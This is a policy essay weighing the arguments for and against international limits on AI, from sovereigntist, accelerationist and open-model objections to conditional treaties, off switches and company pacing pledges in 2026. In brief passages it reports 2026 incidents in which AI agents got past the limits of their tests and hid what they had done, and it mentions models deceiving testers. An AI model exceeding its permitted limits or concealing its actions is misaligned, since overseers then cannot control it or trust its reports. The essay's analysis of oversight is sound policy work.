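Supporters of mutual deterrence want rival governments to hold each other back, even if only by threats. Others reject binding international limits on AI, and most of them fall into four groups. Sovereigntists don't want foreigners making rules for their country. Accelerationists dislike any rule that slows AI, whoever makes it. Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, fear that global rules would hand the technology to a few companies. Some scholars think AI is a normal technology and controls designed for superintelligence would do more harm than good.

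Opponents of international control agree on little else, and a domestic law could divide them. Suppose Congress required a federal licence for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A sovereigntist could vote for it, while an accelerationist would oppose it as strongly as a treaty. An open-model advocate would ask whether licensed developers could still publish their weights. The scholars would probably oppose the licence but support a law that made developers report accidents.

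### Four routes to the same refusal

President Trump argued for national control of AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said there was "no global government" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to *President Trump At The UN* (Tulsa Today, 2026). *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he also said whoever masters the technology first wins, and that the people warning about AI had given false warnings about global warming. These last two claims are arguments for speed rather than sovereignty, and the climate comparison is poor because the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming.

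Vice President JD Vance had made a fuller case at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. But he also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage AI instead of strangling it, so his position leaves room for some shared rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was blunter at the New Delhi summit a year later: "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still endorse the summit's declaration because it was not binding.

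Accelerationists value technological progress in itself. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, defined accelerationism in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He listed existential risk, the possibility that something might wipe out humanity, among the ideas he called enemies. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, went further in "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" (2022), which he co-wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Followers of e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, think the universe favours the growth of intelligence and that people should help this along. Verdon and his co-author wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Someone who accepts that might not object to machines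 replacing humanity. Because most people would, including many who want faster AI, Verdon's reasons for speed are much harder to defend than the usual ones about medicine and growth.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that campaigns about AI risk would end in a different catastrophe, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". That month he signed a statement organised by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which called the belief that only closed models can keep people safe "naive at best, dangerous at worst". LeCun accepts rules for products that use AI but objects to rules for research and development, partly because he doesn't think today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence. The best objection to open models is that a published model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be dangerous, and anyone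 who downloads it can train its safeguards away. Open-model advocates reply that defenders and independent researchers get the same access, so more people find the flaws. That reply is stronger for hacking, where defenders can fix a flaw within days, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine can take months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the remaining view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They count important technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal, and expect AI to change society over decades, only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change. Factory owners took almost 40 years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, through better defences, incident reporting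 and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology".

The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against the calmer parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because the agents got past the limits of their tests and hid what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the outcome resembled an ordinary security failure. Staff noticed the attack on Hugging Face, the company defended itself, and people stopped the agents. One summer's incidents cannot settle the dispute over whether recovery will still work against more capable agents.

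### Would a global body hold too much power?

Opponents of a world authority argue that a body limiting AI everywhere would have to know what every large computer is doing and be able to stop owners who break its rules. They add that people who hold such powers tend to extend them, and that nobody could escape a worldwide authority by moving abroad or count on a rival country to resist it.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gives this argument a religious form, though readers can accept it without the theology. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he said that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about "Armageddon" and existential risk. Thiel said that people's default answer to such risks is a single world government, which he considers a danger in its own right. He was partly answering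 philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that cheap, highly destructive technologies might require mass surveillance and effective global governance. When Douthat suggested that such a tyrant might welcome Palantir's software, Thiel said he did not think that was what he was doing.

The best objection to Thiel's argument is that power is already concentrating without any world authority, as Guterres has warned. A company that built superintelligence first could have as much power as the world government Thiel fears, and nobody would have voted for it. Thiel's side can reply that a government can tax, sue or break up a company, while no higher authority could restrain a world government. This reply works only while governments remain stronger than the companies, and a decisive lead in AI might end that.

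The proposals also differ too much to be judged together. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a government. The argument is strong against a body that could switch off the world's chips, as in the pause-button design, but weak against a shared register of incidents.

LeCun's worry about capture has a similar structure. Complying with safety rules costs large and small companies roughly the same, so large companies can afford it more easily and may ask for such rules in order to keep competitors out. Regulators can exempt small developers by setting a compute threshold. A rule that begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, doesn't cover a startup that trains with 10²³. But if officials kept lowering the threshold, as the pause-button design requires, the rule could eventually cover the startup.

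People who fear concentrated power do not necessarily want AI to be developed faster. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, asked his followers on X whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. He ran nine versions of the poll, with companies, governments and multinational bodies as the monopolist, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, and many probably distrusted central control already, but the argument that concentrated power is a reason for speed is meant to persuade people like them.

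### Would a treaty bind only the honest?

Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance. On this view, democracies would obey a treaty because courts, journalists and employees would expose any cheating. China would cheat without being caught in time and would gain a large advantage.

The argument needs each of these steps, and the third depends on what inspectors can see. They can already count chips but cannot yet prove what a training run did. The argument is therefore very strong against a promise that nobody checks, but weaker against a limit on huge data centres, at least while better algorithms have not made them unnecessary.

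The last step conflicts with another argument against a treaty. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that societies take decades to absorb AI, a secret model that is a year ahead would give its owner only a modest advantage, and cheating on a treaty would hardly be worth the risk. Anyone who opposes a treaty on the grounds that AI is a normal technology and also that a small lead is decisive needs to explain how both can be true.

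It is also odd for the leader to fear a freeze more than its rival does. If the United States is ahead and both sides stopped, it would stay ahead. Opponents of a freeze usually reply that China would spend it copying what American laboratories had already done. MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead suggests that this would not take long, but if China caught up and then stopped, it would still not have overtaken the United States.

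### What delay costs

Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that blocking AI that would have prevented deaths is "a form of murder". His argument holds only if AI would save many lives, rules would delay it, and going faster would add little risk. The comparison with murder adds little, because every safety rule delays something, and few people consider it murder to require a clinical trial.

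Medicine has examples on both sides. In the early 1960s the US Food and Drug Administration withheld approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere. Critics fault the agency for approving beta blockers, a heart medicine, years after European regulators did. Whether caution leads to more deaths depends on the product, and regulators often have to decide before anyone knows whether delay will do more harm than good.

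Most supporters of limits would accept that delaying AI leads to deaths, but would disagree with Andreessen about the size of the risk, which he thinks is tiny. If the risk of extinction were one in 100,000, the rough calculation used earlier for a halt would justify a delay of less than two days. His conclusion would then follow, but the manifesto contains no evidence for any particular number.

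Advocates of resilience can argue that the harm from a pause would vary by field. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and today's AI models have already proposed 500 good candidates, a one-year pause in training larger models would delay no patient's treatment, unless a newer model would have proposed better drugs. Where trials, factories or training staff are the bottleneck, governments could save more lives by expanding that capacity than by speeding up the next model. In mathematics or programming, where people can use a result immediately, a pause would delay benefits from the first day.

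### Is national law enough?

Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The reasoning is that harm happens to people in particular countries, which have their own courts and regulators, so a global rule would add only bureaucracy. Existing laws do cover a lot. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes in the United States whether or not the criminal uses AI.

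The Australian breach is a good test of whether national law is enough. The victim was a government in Canberra, but OpenAI, its staff and its records are mostly in California. Australian police can investigate, but they cannot inspect a San Francisco data centre, and Australian law cannot decide how OpenAI tests its agents before they reach the internet. Criminal law also works best against people who intend harm, and OpenAI did not intend the break-in.

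Defenders of national law can point to cybercrime, which also causes harm across borders. Under the Budapest Convention of 2001, about 80 countries, including the United States, have agreed to criminalise certain acts and help each other collect evidence. Each country keeps its own police and courts, and no world body gives them orders. This shows that states can deal with such harm without a global regulator. But the convention is itself a treaty, so it supports a narrower claim than Trump's.

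The administration weakens its case for relying on existing law by opposing some of those laws. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the department that was supposed to oversee AI the additional job of removing some of the rules for it.

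### What Washington has put in place of global rules

A week after his UN speech, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, so that they don't hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
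- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

The accord creates no law, appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company can therefore choose and pay the auditor who judges it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This openness to regulation fits a defense of national sovereignty better than accelerationism, since a strict accelerationist would not want the government to codify anything.

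Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, also includes Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By 16 October the force had started work and told AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It should advise the president in about February 2027. If it recommends making reporting compulsory, that would be the clearest sign that national control means more than refusing foreign control.

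The midterm elections on 3 November weakened Trump's party without changing his policy. Two days later the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to keep foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its mandate covers theft and misuse but not misbehaviour by developers' own agents, the failure that caused the most alarm in 2026.

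Early counts gave the Democrats at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Even if they won the two Senate and 25 House races still open, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto. Any AI law that Trump opposes would therefore need many Republican votes. The new majorities can still hold hearings and demand documents from January, and the public may learn more about the companies' controls from those than from the accord.

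Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported that Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, though he granted that AI had "some bad elements". On 3 December his officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates. Each company is to hire its auditor and form its internal team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quoted the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then too. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, though a company that missed one would still face no penalty.

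### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin is hard to place because he shares the accelerationists' optimism and much of the pause campaigners' fear. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking information, but is much more cautious about those that help an attacker or a central authority. Andreessen treats nearly all technology as good, whereas Buterin thinks the order in which things are invented matters. For example, an engineered virus would kill fewer people if public buildings had cheap air filters before AI made such viruses easy to create.

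The main objection to d/acc is that defensive technologies are hard to separate from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for thieves. Defence is also slower when every building needs an air filter and an attacker needs only one building without a filter. Buterin can reply that subsidies for defence don't require anyone to sort technologies perfectly, and that better air filters would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. This makes d/acc a sensible policy for almost every camp, but it does not help much against a superintelligence that acts on its own.

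He seems to accept this limit. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, he favoured making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want governments to build a "soft pause" into industrial-scale AI hardware, so that they could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Each machine would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and the signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured country.

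This is stricter than most proposals for an international agency, and it comes from someone often listed among the accelerationists. In effect, he favors building resilience now and keeping a global brake in reserve. The all-or-nothing signature is meant to address the fear of concentrated power, because the bodies could stop everyone but could not favor anyone. Each of the three would still have a great deal of power because it could threaten to withhold its signature, though its home country would lose its own computing along with everyone else's.

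### Refusing global rules while talking to Beijing

The Trump administration is the other hard case, because it rejects global control of AI but has opened a dialogue on AI risk with China. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that he said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The Chinese account quoted in the same article was vaguer and mentioned only keeping AI under human control.

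The administration also signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, on 15 November to protect sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations* records that in his September 2025 UN speech, Trump proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role".

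The administration's position is more consistent if it objects to an authority above the state, because a government that talks to another government can refuse each proposal and leave when it likes. On that reading, the administration is sovereigntist and only partly accelerationist, since a promise to keep people in charge of military AI slows down at least one use of it. Someone who counts every agreement between states as international governance would call the position hypocritical.

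The promise will be hard to keep without a way to check it, because nobody can tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a target. To get proof, either government would have to let the other's experts look at its systems. Sovereignty does not rule that out. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Utah for 13 years and American inspectors did the same in Russia, with no world body involved. Trump withdrew from the treaty in 2019 and accused Russia of cheating. A sovereigntist can read this as proof that rivals break their word, or that two governments can catch a breach and leave a treaty without a global regulator.

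## Conditional positions: build the capacity now, bind later

Holders of conditional positions want inspectors, chip registers, agreed tests and legal powers in place before any international limit on AI becomes binding. Buterin's soft pause would work in roughly this way, with the mechanism built into the world's AI hardware but unused until an emergency.

Under a conditional position, training continues unless something goes wrong, whereas a conditional pause, such as PauseAI's, stops training first. Both could use the same inspectors, but they differ on whether training should continue while nobody knows how dangerous AI is.

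### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific protective step if a specific capability or event appears. A complete one specifies the capability or event, the evidence that would show it, the action that follows and who will judge the evidence. Suppose governments promise that if a model can help untrained people make a biological weapon, its developer must keep it off the market. That promise specifies the capability and the action, but not the evidence or who will judge it.

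The hard part of a conditional position is getting the evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researcher Luca Righetti on this problem. He argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Righetti suggests first choosing a result that would convince policymakers and the public, such as one from a randomised controlled trial, and then designing a test that could produce it.

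In an invented example, a national safety institute asks 200 untrained volunteers to carry out harmless steps that resemble the dangerous ones, half using the model and half using only the web. Twelve of the 100 with the model succeed, compared with five of the 100 without it. The success rate has more than doubled, but even if the model gave no help, a gap that large would appear by chance in roughly one trial in ten. The result would trigger a commitment that requires only a doubled success rate, but not one that requires the usual scientific standard of one in 20.

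A rule about the burden of proof could settle the matter. Righetti assumes that policymakers have to show danger, so a model with an unclear result would go on sale. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted the 2023 compute cap treaty, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", so the same result would keep the model off the market. The developer would then add safeguards, and the institute would repeat the trial. All of this has to happen before anyone publishes the weights, because it can't be done afterwards.

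### A treaty, an off switch and a drawer

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with two triggers. Training a model above a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, the company's information security and its management. If the auditors found the risks unacceptable, an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work. The system would resemble a licensing agency, but development would continue unless the institutes found a reason to stop it. The existing network of institutes cannot give companies orders, so governments would have to grant it that power.

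Treaty proposals differ widely on where to set such a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the first three but not the last. A fixed threshold also allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review it at least once a year in Geneva, while other researchers suggest every couple of months. If efficiency triples each year, a company that trained just before the yearly review could get three times as much out of the same permitted computation as a year earlier.

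The audits are the weaker trigger, since the UK's safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They can find particular dangers and so justify a pause, but they cannot show that a pause is unnecessary.

MIRI goes further, proposing an off switch that would let states halt frontier development everywhere. It imagines governments recognising an AI disaster as a warning, pausing briefly, and using the pause to prepare a long moratorium. The United States could pause alone if it were confident that other countries' AI posed no threat yet, and use its restraint as leverage for a global agreement. MIRI thinks an international pause from the start would be safer and easier politically. It would also let states use the switch without a disaster, so the off switch is a conditional position for governments that doubt the danger, while MIRI sees it as a first step to a halt.

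In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that meaningful agreements will come only after shocks. He says the United States wants little from other countries on AI, and verification would require both great powers to show rivals secrets they guard closely. Governments would also change their minds about AI during negotiations. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as consumer regulation and almost failed once AI became a political issue.

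Leicht begins with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race went on for years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He thinks the best guide to how such agreements could work may be the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He therefore wants experts to keep short proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of the officials who would use them, so that governments at a late-night crisis meeting can adopt one part without the rest. He warns that agreements made in a crisis can be terrible, as the Treaty of Versailles was after its negotiators sidelined the experts.

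Events in 2026 partly tested this view. After the summer's break-ins, governments produced an incident channel, a voluntary accord and a non-binding call, all quick and most narrow, as Leicht expected. None of them limits what anyone may build. Leicht could answer that the break-ins harmed the leading countries too little to count as a real shock, but this answer would make his claim hard to test, because any shock that doesn't lead to a treaty could be called too small.

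MIRI and Leicht also mean different things by capacity. A government can prepare drafts and well-informed diplomats at little expense and without any rival's agreement. Inspectors need a treaty before they can enter foreign data centres, and Leicht argues that the treaty will not come before the shock. National measures avoid some of this problem. *Beyond our control*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI support export bills, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. The bill is meant to keep chips from China, but the same records could later help inspectors enforce a treaty.

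### What AI companies and their staff proposed in 2026

In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Because the signatories asked for tools rather than limits, the letter is the plainest example of building capacity first.

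The signatories did not necessarily want AI to advance more slowly than it does today. Dean Ball, who signed, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's", as quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. This makes sense if AI is about to speed up its own development. If progress would otherwise become ten times faster, a limit of three times today's rate would slow it severely but still allow much faster progress than now.

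Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would start with American rules and extend them abroad later. They argue that domestic limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that:

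- companies admit outside evaluators with roughly the access that employees have
- democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI
- the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI followed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation. Companies would assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The most specific principle is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the period substantially.

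If a company finished training such a model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would require its researchers to use an older model to write code and run experiments for the next generation until 30 April. People could study the new model in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress by January was too slow, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

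Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that these measures would gain little time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since other research at the company continues. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two".

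Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure only how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The waiting period would also give people time to notice that a model deceives its testers before it writes its successor's code, which could matter a lot even if superintelligence arrived no later. Lifland supports the waiting period but would rather pause AI research now and negotiate with China.

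Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a well-aligned system might be too far beyond human understanding to control. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the criteria for passing the first should focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

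OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at solving problems without approaching the limit.

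The two companies disagree most about who should be the judge. Amodei wants a law and an agency, while Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on common standards and do not say who would verify compliance.

| Proposal | Capacity built first | Trigger | Limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues: treaty | Audits | Compute threshold, then unacceptable risk | Pause in development | Network of safety institutes |
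| MIRI: off switch | Monitoring and power to halt | A disaster, or a decision not to wait for one | Short pause, then moratorium | Governments |
| Leicht: drafts in the drawer | Short texts, informed officials | A shock | Narrow agreement | Heads of government |
| July letter | Tools for pacing | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Amodei: waiting period | Tests, embedded evaluators | A much more capable model | 60 to 90 days before it helps build others | An agency |
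| OpenAI: limits relative to people | Shared measures | Successive capability thresholds | No progress without safeguards | None named |

Only the July letter and the proposals in the first three rows of the table are international by design. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would address what states should do together only if other countries adopted them.

### What the option is worth

The main argument for this position is that it preserves the option to decide later, with better information. Strict limits now would waste a great deal if AI proved manageable, but having no way to impose them could be disastrous if it did not. Building the capacity to impose limits would do less harm than either mistake. MIRI calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a potentially catastrophic technology, but people who share Thiel's fear of a world authority dispute this.

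A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose an uncontrolled danger would cause a loss of 100 units, strict limits a loss of 15, and building the capacity to impose them a loss of 2. Suppose also that limits remove the danger completely if they come in time.

| Chance that the danger is real | Chance of a warning in time | Do nothing | Bind now | Build, then wait |
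|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 15 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 15 | 11.2 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 15 | 16.7 |

In the first row, building and waiting costs 2 for the capacity, 4 for cases where the warning fails and 0.9 for cases where states have to impose limits. With a 10% danger, this beats doing nothing only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 24%. With a 30% danger, binding now costs less than building and waiting unless warnings are more reliable than in the table, which is one reason people who expect catastrophe want an immediate halt.

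The result therefore depends on a warning, and MIRI doubts one will come. Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* cites evidence that AI systems might start doing essentially all the work of building their successors as early as the summer of 2027. If they do, a warning could arrive months before the danger, or after it.

Supporters can reply by setting triggers early. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months and governments need a year to act, the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous task length. The evidence would be weak then, and many people would call the limit premature. If inspectors and legal powers already existed and governments could act within four months, the trigger could be set at half the dangerous length. Building capacity early is useful even to people who distrust early triggers, because it lets governments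 wait for better evidence.

But the option also loses value over time because, as MIRI points out, chips would be much harder to monitor if production spread. Governments that wait for a shock before they start counting chips may no longer be able to count them all.

### Triggers, promises and the people holding the switch

A vague trigger can excuse almost any decision. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This commitment names a capability and an action but not the evidence that would trigger it, and the company is the judge. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. Altman called OpenAI's limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).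 Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

A waiting period avoids part of this problem because nobody has to prove danger before it begins, but someone still has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could release ten upgrades of 5% each, which together make a model 63% better, and argue that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement, which he calls generous, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

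Companies can also drop their promises or keep them in ways nobody can check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's training run and will not see the run begin. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the delay more believable, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but it weakens the idea that November's announcement was a new sacrifice. According to Tech Trenches, an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, so a single refusal would have released the company from it. The new delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic decides when it ends.

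Amodei wants a law because he thinks nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Laws are harder to drop than promises, and the embedded evaluators could check the dates. However, Zvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments also reverse their commitments. The 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs lasted 15 months, and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it. A treaty can make leaving harder, as MIRI's draft does by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters first, but few governments would sign such terms for a danger they consider hypothetical.

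California may build some of this capacity before any treaty exists. Its governor has recommended that the state be able to order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the computing power that companies give to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says the recommendations are going to the legislature, which returns on 7 December. The measures would apply to most of the leading American companies, but California could not inspect data centres in China.

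Any such power could be abused. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out competitors, but that complaint is weaker here because rules that apply only at the frontier would not affect most startups. The objection about officials is serious. In the first row of the calculation, a 4% chance that officials would use the new powers to do 100 units of harm would raise the expected loss of building and waiting from 6.9 to 10.9, which is worse than doing nothing.

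Amodei would require governments to follow a defined administrative process when they block models, to prevent arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland sees "many huge problems" in giving governments this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Neither reply protects people from a government that ignores its own procedures.

Dividing the power between several bodies would help, but it would also make one kind of error more likely. If three bodies must all agree to a halt, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the halt happens only 73% of the time. If any one of them can order it, and each has a 5% chance of doing so without good reason, there is a 14% chance of a needless halt. Buterin's soft pause uses the second arrangement, since the machines stop whenever one of the three bodies withholds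 its signature.

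## Who has changed position, 2015–2026

Several people who now ask for conditional limits on AI wanted something else a few years ago. Someone has changed position only if a dated statement or act shows a new goal, instrument or set of conditions. A change of tone is not enough. Suppose a chief executive said in 2023 that AI carried serious risks and in 2026 that it might kill everyone, but both times asked only that companies publish their safety tests. Her position would be the same. It would have changed if she had asked for a licensing agency the second time, even if she had described the danger in the same words as in 2023.

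People who appear to have changed position may have revised their estimate of the risk or their view of what is feasible, such as whether China would join a pause. Others may have a new stake in the outcome, for example because they have started an AI company. Others may have only relabeled an old view.

The reasons for a change of position are hard to tell apart from outside, and several can apply at once. Timing helps a little, because an interest that appeared after the new view probably didn't cause it. Actions that involve a sacrifice help more. A company loses sales when it delays a product, but gives up nothing by asking for a law nobody is about to pass.

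### Two executives who asked for rules, stopped, and asked again

In early 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and that governments should regulate its development. He suggested that self-improving software should need human approval at each step, and that past a certain point developers should work only on computers disconnected from networks. He, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

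In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could take licences away. OpenAI proposed an international authority the following week. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU and require "heavy-handed" government approval in advance, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

A licence is a form of approval in advance, so this was a change in the policy instrument Altman favoured, although Cruz's wording invited the answer. A change in interests explains this better than a lower estimate of the risk. OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round, and the new president wanted fewer rules. The economist Kaushik Basu's *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* quotes Altman on "successfully navigating massive risks", from an essay he published in 2023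 and updated in 2025.

OpenAI's lobbying had never fully matched Altman's speeches. In June 2023, Time reported that the company had pressed EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws.

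Altman changed position again in September 2026, when he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", NDTV Profit reported. Under his 2023 position, an agency would have issued licences, whereas developers would now agree on standards among themselves.

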